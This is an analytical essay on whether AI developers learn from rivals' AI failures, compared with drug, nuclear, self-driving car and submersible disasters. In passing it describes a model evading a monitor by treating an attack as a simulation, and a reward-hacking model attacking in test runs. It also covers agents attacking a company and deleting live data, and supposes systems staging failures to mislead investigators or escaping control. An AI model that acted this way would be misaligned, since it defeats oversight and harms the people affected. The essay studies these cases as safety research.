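People disagree about whether AI failures can teach engineers much. Some think discussions of warning shots focus too much on frightening the public. In their view, accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers detailed real cases to study and try to reproduce under controlled conditions. Air-crash investigators work this way. Everyone already wants aircraft to be safe, and investigators learn things from crashes that nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone. Supporters of this view conclude that waiting until AI is safe before using it would not work, because safety research needs experience of real use. They would find and fix problems while they are small, though they admit this isn't guaranteed to work.

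In the supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the comparison with aviation. After a fire killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Worn insulation had exposed a wire near a leaky cooling pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. The engineers fixed the design, and fifteen of the next sixteen missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without learning what went wrong inside it. They compare developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison. The alchemists can see that something is dangerous, but they can't avoid it because they don't know that it is mercury.

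The investigations of 2026 support parts of both positions. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that nobody had done, or could do, a detailed analysis of what goes wrong inside an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues have since ruled out one tempting explanation and reproduced the failure in a rival's models. But neither they nor Anthropic could trace the failure to a cause as definite as the worn wire.

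Engineers can learn something from a failure without finding its root cause. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the attack as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it. Any developer whose monitors read a model's reasoning can check for the same weakness. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. That suggests developers should repeat important limits throughout a long task.

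An alchemist could also have learned to avoid mercury without understanding why it was harmful, by noticing that only people who heated it fell ill. This comparison requires some people who didn't heat it. If every developer shares a cause of misalignment, there may be no developer without it to compare against, so the causes that matter most to other developers are also the hardest to find this way.

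Developers can get around this by creating the comparison themselves. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on another company. None of Anthropic's eight released models reproduced the attack. Anthropic then tested a model it had deliberately trained to exploit loopholes for reward, which attacked in 38 percent of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's failure in this way because OpenAI had published what happened.

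### Could a system influence the lesson?

All of this assumes that a failure is an honest mistake. A sufficiently capable system might instead fail on purpose, in a way that misleads investigators. It could stage attempts to seize power but stop whenever its developer added a certain instruction. The developer would conclude that the instruction works and rely on it for more powerful systems. Or a system that had already copied itself elsewhere could fail conspicuously to try to frighten governments into halting its competitors. Most sciences don't face this difficulty, because the things they study don't know they are being measured and can't predict what investigators will conclude.

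None of the known incidents looks staged. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they had done. Staging a failure would also require a system to predict how investigators think, and careless developers' systems are usually less capable than the leading models. Their failures are therefore easier to take at face value. However, what investigators learn from a system too weak to deceive them may not apply to a more capable one.

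Replays offer some protection against a staged failure, which would have to look consistent across hundreds of altered versions of the same events. But they help only if the system can't tell it is in a replay, and even Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of their replays because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

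## Would the incident be dismissed as amateur error?

Trying to reproduce another company's failure in its own models takes a developer time and money, so it will do this only if it thinks the failure might be relevant. Many organisations decide too early that failures elsewhere are irrelevant to them. *Distancing Through Differencing* (Richard Cook and David Woods, 2006) gave this habit its name. People who hear of an accident elsewhere focus on how the place, staff and circumstances differ from their own, and conclude that they have nothing to learn.

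### The fire that couldn't happen here

Cook and Woods describe a chemical fire that broke out during machine maintenance in the clean room of a large American factory that made high-technology products. Automatic safety systems put it out. The American staff knew that the company had already had a similar fire at a plant overseas. According to Surfing Complexity's *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off* (2026), a blog post about software failures, the American staff had decided that the overseas workers were less skilled, less motivated and less careful. After the American fire, workers on a different shift in the same part of the factory blamed the lower skills of the shift on duty.

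The explanation had stayed the same, although "them" now meant people working at another time of day rather than people in another country. This suggests that it had little to do with evidence about either fire. The company was effective by almost every standard, and its managers and safety officers had taken the same narrow view of the overseas fire as its workers. A good record therefore doesn't protect an organisation from distancing. It may even make distancing easier, because a careful developer does differ from a careless one. This is only one case, so it can't show how common distancing is.

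Any two organisations have many differences and many things in common. Reviewers who stop once they find a difference never reach the common features, where the lessons would be. Cook and Woods therefore warn against discarding an event because it looks dissimilar on the surface. Once the company in their example looked past the surface differences, its response to the fire changed.

An xAI engineer blamed the unapproved February 2025 change to Grok's instructions on a colleague who had come from OpenAI. Three months later, somebody again changed the instructions without approval.

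Surfing Complexity describes a more recent case, in which an AI agent destroyed the live data of a company called PocketOS in 2026. Many people who read the founder's account concluded that he was a fool. But Railway, the supplier whose interface had let the agent delete the data, changed its system to make such accidents less likely. The change also protects Railway's other customers, including any who thought this could happen only to PocketOS.

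The same post goes too far when it argues that saying someone "should have known" about a risk makes no sense because nobody can be blamed for not knowing something. A company can be at fault for not checking. But a careless company's failure can still matter to others. Railway's interface needed fixing even if PocketOS took foolish risks.

### Telling distancing from reasonable discounting

Careless developers make many mistakes of their own, so even an impartial engineer would give their failures less weight. We can tell this from distancing by asking whether the engineer can name a safeguard that would have prevented the failure, and has tested it. Saying "our people are more careful" isn't enough, but the engineer could cite a rule that nobody can change the company's chatbot instructions without a second person's approval, which the company can test by asking an employee to try changing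 them alone.

A test of whether a safeguard would have prevented an incident has to match what went wrong. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, a rival might have said that its own filter would have caught them. It could have checked by giving its own model the three instructions that xAI blamed, showing it hateful posts, and counting how many bad replies got past the filter. It would also have needed to vary the wording, because a safeguard that stops an exact copy of a failure may miss a similar one.

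Passing such a test justifies discounting only that type of failure. An approval rule might have prevented the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May. It might not have helped in July, when a code update accidentally restored old instructions, because a reviewer could easily have approved the update without noticing them.

### How outsiders interpreted the Grok incident

Researchers at rival companies mostly blamed xAI's practices. Al-Sibai reports that Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the scandal "completely irresponsible". Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to criticise a competitor, but that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek usually published the kind of system card that Grok 4 lacked. He also couldn't tell whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who had called the launch reckless,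 admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results would have called for more safeguards.

Barak and Marks named specific practices, which is better than calling xAI incompetent. But a system card for Grok 4 could not have prevented the antisemitic posts, because they appeared the day before xAI launched that model. Testing every change to Grok's instructions might have prevented them. A rival that tested its models still could not safely assume it was immune, since OpenAI's excessively flattering update to GPT-4o had reached users less than three months earlier.

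Judging short public posts as accident investigations would be unfair, and both researchers' employers may have checked their own systems privately. Criticism can also pressure a careless company to improve. xAI published a safety report the following month, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

80,000 Hours' *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* treats the same incident as a warning about steering AI in general. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks.) The article says the incident may be one of the best warnings people will get before something goes wrong that nobody can quickly patch. It notes that xAI fixed the problem within 16 hours only by reverting to an earlier version, and it links Grok to two Microsoft chatbots that also misbehaved in public, Tay in 2016 and Bing in 2023.

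Part of this argument is that a reckless company makes everyone less safe, directly and by giving its competitors a reason to be reckless too. That could be true even if xAI's mistakes were entirely its own. But the question in the title assumes that other developers also lack reliable control over how their models behave. The Microsoft cases give this some support, but the three chatbots worked differently and may have failed for different reasons.

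80,000 Hours also exaggerates when it claims that "We’re only as safe as our least safe AI company". If one developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, nine others have a 1 percent chance each, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. Making the worst developer as safe as the others would cut this to just under 10 percent, a large improvement that leaves more than half of the risk.

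| Interpretation of the July incident | What it implies for other developers | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's practices were at fault | Keep up the practices that xAI lacked | Find out whether those practices would catch a bad code update |
| Developers in general can't reliably control their models' behaviour | Expect similar failures | Give their own models the instructions that xAI blamed |
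| One reckless company endangers everyone | Support minimum standards for the whole industry | See whether competitors cut their testing to keep up with it |

Rivals have a motive to blame xAI's practices, because that is the only interpretation here that lets them carry on as before. Evidence of a wider problem was easy to find, since the same Fortune article mentions a report that listed Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 as showing dangerous behaviour such as deception.

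### Is a warning shot an observation or a conclusion?

People had already disagreed in much the same way about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023 it threatened users, called them liars and insisted it was in love with one of them. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Evan Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned it. That would make the failure their own mistake. But he also raised a "scary hypothesis", that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

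The blog Cold Takes answered "yes and no" to whether these were the first signs of serious risk from AI. Its best guess was that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own, though acting out a story could be dangerous too. This is a reasonable way to discount the incident, because the guess concerned how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and better information could have shown it to be wrong. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* reached a much more alarmed conclusion from the same events, stressing how capable the chatbot seemed and how much money Microsoft stood to gain by challenging Google in search.

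The pseudonymous writer Gwern looked back on the episode in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) and argued that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. People can disagree about whether an incident was a warning shot or a minor bug that is easy to patch, because by definition nothing terrible happened. If something had, they would call it a disaster. Gwern compares this to soldiers who fire warning shots at a car approaching a checkpoint. If the car keeps coming and they kill the driver, nobody calls the fatal shot a warning shot. People who promise to take AI deception seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising to believe in the risk once something has convinced them of it.

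Gwern also expects early failures to be unconvincing because they will look amateurish, or even endearing. When a small child threatens to kill someone, adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people. Parents with reason to doubt this about their own child would find the threat much less funny. Nobody has such a reason to trust that an AI system will grow out of its threats, but people laughed at Bing anyway. They set its words to music and joked about its persona, "Sydney". In August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

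Gwern argues in an essay that Microsoft's patches never fixed the underlying problem, and notes that similar personas appeared in later models from other companies, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without the usual fine-tuning. Those later personas are weaker evidence than they seem because, by Gwern's own account, the training data probably included text about Sydney, and the models may just have been imitating it. This does suggest an unusual way for one company's failure to spread to other developers' models, which are trained on what people write about it.

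Daniel Kokotajlo's definition of a warning shot is circular, but a definition that only requires an event to give people reason to act is not. Gwern is still right that people can argue about what an event means, but they can limit the argument by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. For example, a developer could commit to reviewing its own containment whenever another company reports that an agent has copied itself to an outside computer. The developer would then find it harder to dismiss the event as a minor bug.

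### Do warnings persuade only the prepared?

Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argues that events persuade only people who already understand what they would mean. She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it decides this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some people start debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive. The next such event worries everyone less because they have heard of one before.

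Elmore's example of a successful warning is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew many linguists thought a machine would need built-in grammar rules to use language well. When she saw a program converse without them, she concluded that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and within months she left her job to campaign. She recommends teaching people a general understanding of AI risk instead of specific scenarios, since people who expect one scenario may not recognise another.

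One person's experience is weak evidence for such a broad claim. titotal expects almost the opposite, that the public would react strongly to any deaths caused by AI and would not care whether the company blamed a glitch. Both could be partly right, because people can be alarmed without knowing what to do. Preparation probably affects how they respond more than how alarmed they are. Preparing people to expect danger from AI may also lead them to mistake an ordinary software fault for misalignment, and each false alarm gives developers a better excuse to ignore the next warning.

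Developers can prepare by assigning someone to read about other companies' failures and keeping a test environment ready to reproduce them. Getting a failure checked then takes less persuasion.

### Does the public blame all AI systems for one?

The public may generalise from one system to others much more readily than developers do. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this in *The AI Double Standard*, using two preregistered online experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the others, it followed the normal procedure to download ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to act immorally, and gave the same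 rating for chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
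| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both chatbots and humans, with no statistically significant difference between them. The harmful act accounted for 13 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared of 0.13). In the second, blame spread to AIs but not to humans, and that difference was significant (partial eta squared of 0.04). The reported standard errors imply that the increase for AIs in general was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a short story about a single assistant. It was about 40 percent of the increase for the AI assistant itself.

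The "double standard" in the title refers to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the harmful act, participants thought that AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

Manoli and colleagues also summarise 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and others, with over 3,000 participants, about mistaken decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI system's mistake affected people's opinion of other AI systems more than a human's mistake affected their opinion of other humans. Participants seemed to think algorithms are more alike than people are. But in a study of 513 people, Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed an AI less for a harmful decision than they blamed a human or a company. If people look for a human to blame after an incident, they may be angry at the developer rather than at AI in general.

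The stories in *The AI Double Standard* named no developers, so the results can't show whether people would excuse a company that claimed to have better safeguards. Ezal also acted deliberately, whereas a real system's intentions are usually in dispute. And participants gave their ratings straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect would last.

None of these studies tested developers, who know much more about how their systems differ and have a commercial interest in stressing the differences. If customers blame all AI for one company's failure, careful developers have more reason to distance themselves from that company in public. They may also have more reason to check their own systems privately, since a second failure would do even more damage. A dismissive public statement is therefore weak evidence that a developer has learned nothing.

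### When a clumsy failure reassures people

A failure that causes little harm can leave people less worried than before, because they may take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated rather than as a sign that it was close. Gwern gives the example of Cold War nuclear near misses, which people cite both as evidence that the world was lucky and as evidence that it was never in much danger. A quick repair can also reassure people. If a company switches off a misbehaving chatbot within a day, they may conclude that companies can always do so.

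Both reactions to a near miss contain some truth. Suppose that people start with no idea how likely a near miss is to turn into a disaster, so that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. After ten near misses without a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the next m near misses is

m / (m + 11)

The chance that the next near miss ends in disaster is therefore only 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, so the ten so far offer some reassurance about the eleventh. But they also show that near misses are common. With one near miss a year, the risk of a disaster in the coming year is 8 percent. If companies then use so many more agents that ten near misses happen in a year, the risk is 48 percent. The formula assumes that future near misses will be like past ones, which becomes less plausible as AI systems grow more capable.

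People often think only about the reassuring part of an incident. Gwern connects this tendency with the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from safe practice, nothing bad happens, and they come to treat the departure as normal. After a major accident, investigators usually find many earlier warnings that people had a reason to ignore at the time.

titotal accepts that a premature attack could make people less careful, because a system that misjudged its chances so badly would probably be bad at attacking too, perhaps laughably so. But titotal thinks this would be a problem only if very few systems ever attacked. If a slightly stronger attack followed, and then another stronger one, people would surely realise what was happening.

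The story titotal tells to illustrate this is less reassuring. In it, people dismiss the first escaped systems as malware, and the next ones because they are so bad at hacking bank accounts and persuading anyone to help them. Governments pass regulations only after a system kills several people to hide a secret biological laboratory. After a few quiet years, people start to trust developers again, and the major powers agree to a near-total ban only after another system releases a virus that kills thousands. The warnings eventually work, but only because no early attack succeeds.

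Whether a series of failures alarms people or accustoms them to danger depends partly on how fast the failures grow. If each does ten times as much damage as the last, even people with short memories will notice. But suppose each does only 50 percent more damage than the last, and people become alarmed only when a failure is at least twice as bad as the one before. They will never become alarmed, even though the twentieth failure will be about 2,200 times as bad as the first. If they compared each failure with the first instead, they would become alarmed at the third.

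Different people may also react to different kinds of incident. Some expect the public to pay attention only when AI causes something like a bank run, but think a rival company's chief executive would react to an enormous lawsuit. A developer can dismiss a competitor's mistake as one it would never have made, but may still want its lawyers to check whether it could face the same claim.

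## Did careless firms' failures change other industries?

Drug makers, nuclear operators, car companies and submersible builders have all had to react to a disaster at an organisation many people considered careless. Some of these industries changed far more than others afterwards, and the number of deaths doesn't explain the difference.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that people had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, before sending out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal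 Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the deaths at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have confirmed it. The firm's owner still denied responsibility, saying there had been no error in manufacture and that nobody could have foreseen the results.

The American Medical Association heard of the first deaths on 11 October, and its laboratory soon identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work recovering the elixir. Some doctors and pharmacists obstructed them. A doctor in South Carolina claimed that none of the five patients he gave it to had died, but an inspector found a bottle with the doctor's label on a man's grave and learned that four of the five were dead. The search recovered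 all but 47 of the 1,920 pints Massengill had made. If people had drunk the recovered elixir and died at the same rate, it would have killed more than 4,000 of them.

Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, and the FDA could seize the elixir only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol. It didn't, so the FDA could accuse the company of misbranding.

According to the FDA, a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths. Congress could act quickly because the bill already existed, but it added a section on new drugs because of the elixir. Manufacturers now had to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. This requirement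 also applied to Massengill's competitors, including any that thought they could not have made the same mistake.

Earlier deaths from careless drug-making had not been enough to change the law. The FDA's commissioner pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years and still was. Elixir Sulfanilamide, by contrast, killed its victims within a few weeks, and a laboratory could identify the poison. In 1962, Congress passed another pending drug bill after thalidomide caused a disaster in Germany and England that the United States had largely escaped. So a failure abroad can also prompt a change in the law, at least when a bill is already pending.

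### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and radioactive fallout spread across Europe.

That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the plant's operators had caused the accident through a very unlikely combination of rule violations. The safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible and did not look for other explanations. However, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) describes some early admissions about the design, and Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told reporters that "the designer failed". The article also mentions a 1977 British assessment that had found the design unacceptable.

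Six years later, the same advisers revised their account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), giving much more weight to the reactor's design, especially the rods meant to shut it down in an emergency. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was lowered from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water also absorbs neutrons, so this briefly sped up the reaction there. The attempt to shut the reactor down may therefore have destroyed it, although the advisers thought this might never be known for certain.

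Several of the operators' supposed violations turned out not to have broken any rule. For example, no rule had prohibited running the reactor continuously at low power, though one should have. The advisers still thought the operators had acted very badly, particularly in changing the test on the spot when it wasn't going to plan.

The Soviet nuclear industry also had plenty of warning before Chernobyl. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the problem with the control rods in 1983. The design organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had revealed related weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused it. The plants belonged to the same state and used the same type of reactor, so nobody could reasonably have called the earlier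 events irrelevant.

A Soviet commission found in 1991 that investigators had known about some of the design faults by early June 1986, but that the papers for the Vienna meeting omitted them. It also cited psychological research that rated Chernobyl's operators "no better, but no worse" than staff at other nuclear plants. If so, replacing them with typical operators would not have removed the danger.

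Soviet engineers began modifying the other reactors soon after the accident, long before the official explanation changed. They added neutron absorbers to the cores, replaced the faulty rods and cut the time it took to insert them from 18 seconds to 12. Anyone who could see these repairs would have learned more from them than from the official explanation, which blamed only the staff. The commission remarked that such extensive repairs were hard to reconcile with that explanation.

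After Chernobyl, Western experts emphasised how different their own reactors were, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts. In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided against changing its rules. The NRC's *Implications of the accident at Chernobyl for safety regulation* cites substantial differences in design, safety features and operation. This was fairly reasonable, because the differences were physical and engineers could check them. The NRC's staff also listed subjects for further work, including accidents at low power, containment and emergency planning. The NRC was already considering most of these.

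The Americans had also had their own accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The US industry made many changes afterward, and according to an early American assessment published by the IAEA, these would probably cover most of the lessons from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. Similarly, failures at some AI developers may not make all developers more careful, because the least careful ones may also pay the least attention to other people's accidents.

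Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO says Chernobyl ended any illusion that operators could work only within their own companies or countries. Its members now run more than 460 reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, many of its programmes followed those of a similar American body the industry set up after Three Mile Island.

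Operators had a reason to join WANO even if their own reactors could not fail the way Chernobyl's did. The accident had made the public and politicians doubt nuclear power in general, so another one anywhere could hurt every operator. WANO's statement on the accident's fortieth anniversary (WANO, 2026) describes good progress on safety since the organization was founded, but an industry body is hardly a neutral judge. WANO's existence is good evidence that operators took the accident seriously, but weaker evidence that their plants became safer.

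### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Local police said shortly afterwards that the crash would have been hard for either a human or a computer driver to avoid, because she had come out of the shadows (quoted in HotHardware's *Waymo Scoffs At Uber*).

The police soon had evidence against this. Four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car at night could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover at its original speed of 45 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected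 Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. When it finally recognised that a collision was imminent, it didn't brake hard, because it was designed not to do so merely to make a crash less severe. It relied on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. In late 2017 it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. Even so, by February 2018 it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, so it should have known the problem was widespread.

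Competitors had to respond long before they knew any of this. Toyota suspended its tests, saying that staff needed time to "emotionally process" the accident and that it couldn't speculate about what the accident meant for the industry (*Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018)). The start-up nuTonomy stopped testing in Boston at the city's request and was reportedly able to resume soon after (The Drive). The chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied some of Uber's self-driving technology, halted its tests worldwide on 27 March, and its shares fell 7.8 percent that day (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018)). Its chief executive said that nobody yet knew what had gone wrong and that he expected investment in the technology to rise (Autoblog (2018)).

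Waymo, the technical leader, gave no sign of stopping. Six days after the crash, its chief executive, John Krafcik, said he had "a lot of confidence" that its cars could handle such a situation (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Transport Topics' *Waymo CEO Krafcik Has ‘A Lot of Confidence’* reports that he meant cases involving a pedestrian, with or without a bicycle, which was at least specific enough for Waymo to test. Krafcik may well have been right, because Uber's system turned out to have basic faults. But he was talking only about the software, and the NTSB criticized Uber most harshly for how it supervised its tests.

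Uber itself changed a lot. It stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded an alarm if the driver looked away. It also set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

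Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. But 20 months later the state still had no process for approving such tests, which the NTSB criticised. Pennsylvania, where Uber had its self-driving headquarters, published guidance within four months. A task force on automated vehicles, which the state had set up in 2016, wrote the guidance, and its members told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it. Permits under the guidance were voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state obtained one.

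The federal government continued to rely on voluntary safety reports. By November 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory but cannot order this.

### The Titan submersible, 2023

In June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, which had built the submersible.

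People in the industry immediately pointed to the vessel's experimental hull and to OceanGate's refusal to have it independently certified. In 2018, five years before the accident, more than three dozen of them had signed a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. They had already identified the missing safeguard, so it is hard to accuse them of inventing a difference afterwards to distance themselves from OceanGate.

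The US Coast Guard reached similar conclusions in August 2025, a little over two years after the deaths. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection among the main contributing factors. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO* reports that Rush had also ignored safety warnings and avoided regulations.

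Careful operators had little to learn about engineering from the Titan disaster, since they already followed the practices that OceanGate had rejected. Governments had more to learn, because they had let a company carry passengers without following those practices. The Coast Guard made 17 recommendations, including stronger oversight of submersibles and better coordination between federal agencies. The Associated Press (2025) also mentions lawsuits and calls for tighter regulation. *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely “Preventable”* (2025) reports that the head of the investigation said companies trying new concepts outside the existing rules needed both stronger oversight and clear options. The industry's warning had not stopped OceanGate, and even after five deaths the official response began with two years of investigation.

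### What statistical studies suggest

Four famous disasters can't show how often organisations learn from failure. Rocket launches offer better data, because there have been thousands of them and it is usually obvious whether one has failed. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how launch organisations performed after different histories of success and failure. It found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly.

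*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations using a new technique. Surgeons learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes, but less from their own failures than from their own successes. KC, Staats and Gino suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, and so see less need to change.

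This supports the idea that one developer's failure can help another, but it gives less reason to expect the developer that failed to improve. xAI and Sakana AI each had a second failure within months of a similar first one, and OceanGate had years of warnings before its submersible imploded.

Studies like these must separate learning from general progress, which is difficult. Suppose an industry's failure rate falls by 5 percent a year simply because materials improve, and each firm's competitors have a total of five failures a year. A naive analysis would find that each failure cuts other firms' failure rate by about 1 percent, even if they had learned nothing from it.

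Rocket launches and heart operations are also unusually easy to learn from, because the attempts resemble one another and people find out quickly whether they worked. Surgeons can talk to the colleague whose patient died. A developer reading about a competitor's misbehaving agent may have only a short public statement, so these results probably overstate how much the developer would learn.

### What separated change from no change?

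All four disasters had identifiable victims who died in ways anyone could understand. That may have been necessary for a strong reaction, but it can't explain why the reactions differed. One death in Tempe led to new guidance in Pennsylvania within months, while the five deaths on the *Titan* led to recommendations after two years.

| Response | How well people understood the cause | Who had already prepared something | Result |
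|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Very well, within days | Congress, with a bill from 1933 | Binding rules in under nine months |
| WANO | Partly; the account changed in 1992 | The US industry, with a similar body | An international association in three years |
| Pennsylvania's guidance | Partly; the NTSB was still investigating | A state task force from 2016 | Voluntary permits in four months |
| Arizona's rules for test cars | Well, by late 2019 | Other states, but not Arizona | No approval process after 20 months |
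| US oversight of submersibles | Well, by 2025 | The industry, which could not compel anyone | Recommendations after two years |

Having a clear cause helped bring about reform in the elixir case, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. Operators founded WANO while the official account of Chernobyl was still misleading, and Arizona failed to act even after the NTSB had told it what was wrong.

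Preparation fits the results better, because in each case that led to fairly quick change, somebody had already done much of the work. But a good plan is not enough if the people who could adopt it don't want to. Arizona chose not to copy California, which had regulated self-driving car tests since 2014, and OceanGate chose not to have its submersible certified.

It mattered whether investigators could get evidence and whether they could make anyone act on their findings. FDA inspectors went through thousands of order slips, and the NTSB used phone records and video to show what Uber's operator had been doing. The IAEA's advisers had to rely on what the Soviet Union chose to give them, and they got the emphasis wrong for six years. The NTSB could not make anyone act on its findings. The FDA nearly couldn't either, and many more people would probably have died if Massengill had called its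 product a "solution".

These patterns come from only five responses. If four possible conditions were each present or absent at random in each case, the chance that at least one of them would match all five outcomes is 1 − (31/32)^4, or about 12 percent. The cases are also famous partly because they led to investigations or laws. Many careless firms have surely had failures that changed nothing and that hardly anyone remembers, so this list makes change look more common than it is.

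### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Some of this applies to AI. In three of the four cases, the first official or company explanation was wrong or badly incomplete, and it came from people who had something to protect or had not yet seen the evidence. AI developers' first explanations have the same weaknesses. Chernobyl also resembles the worry that many copies of one AI model would share a flaw. Every reactor of its type had the faulty rods, and the earlier warnings were useful only if somebody passed them on and acted on them.

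But all four disasters killed people, and none of the incidents described so far at less careful AI developers did. They look more like the near misses at Ignalina and Leningrad, which the Soviet authorities ignored. If industries usually change only after deaths, an embarrassing chatbot or a cheating program is unlikely to change them, even if engineers could learn a lot from it.

Causes are also harder to find inside an AI model. A laboratory could isolate diethylene glycol in a bottle, and engineers could calculate what the graphite in Chernobyl's rods would do. Uber's crash comes closest to the AI cases because its software misjudged its surroundings, but one important fault was a deliberate design choice about when to brake, which engineers could find and remove. Investigators who replayed Mythos 5's attack could rule out an innocent explanation, but they didn't find a comparable design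 choice to remove.

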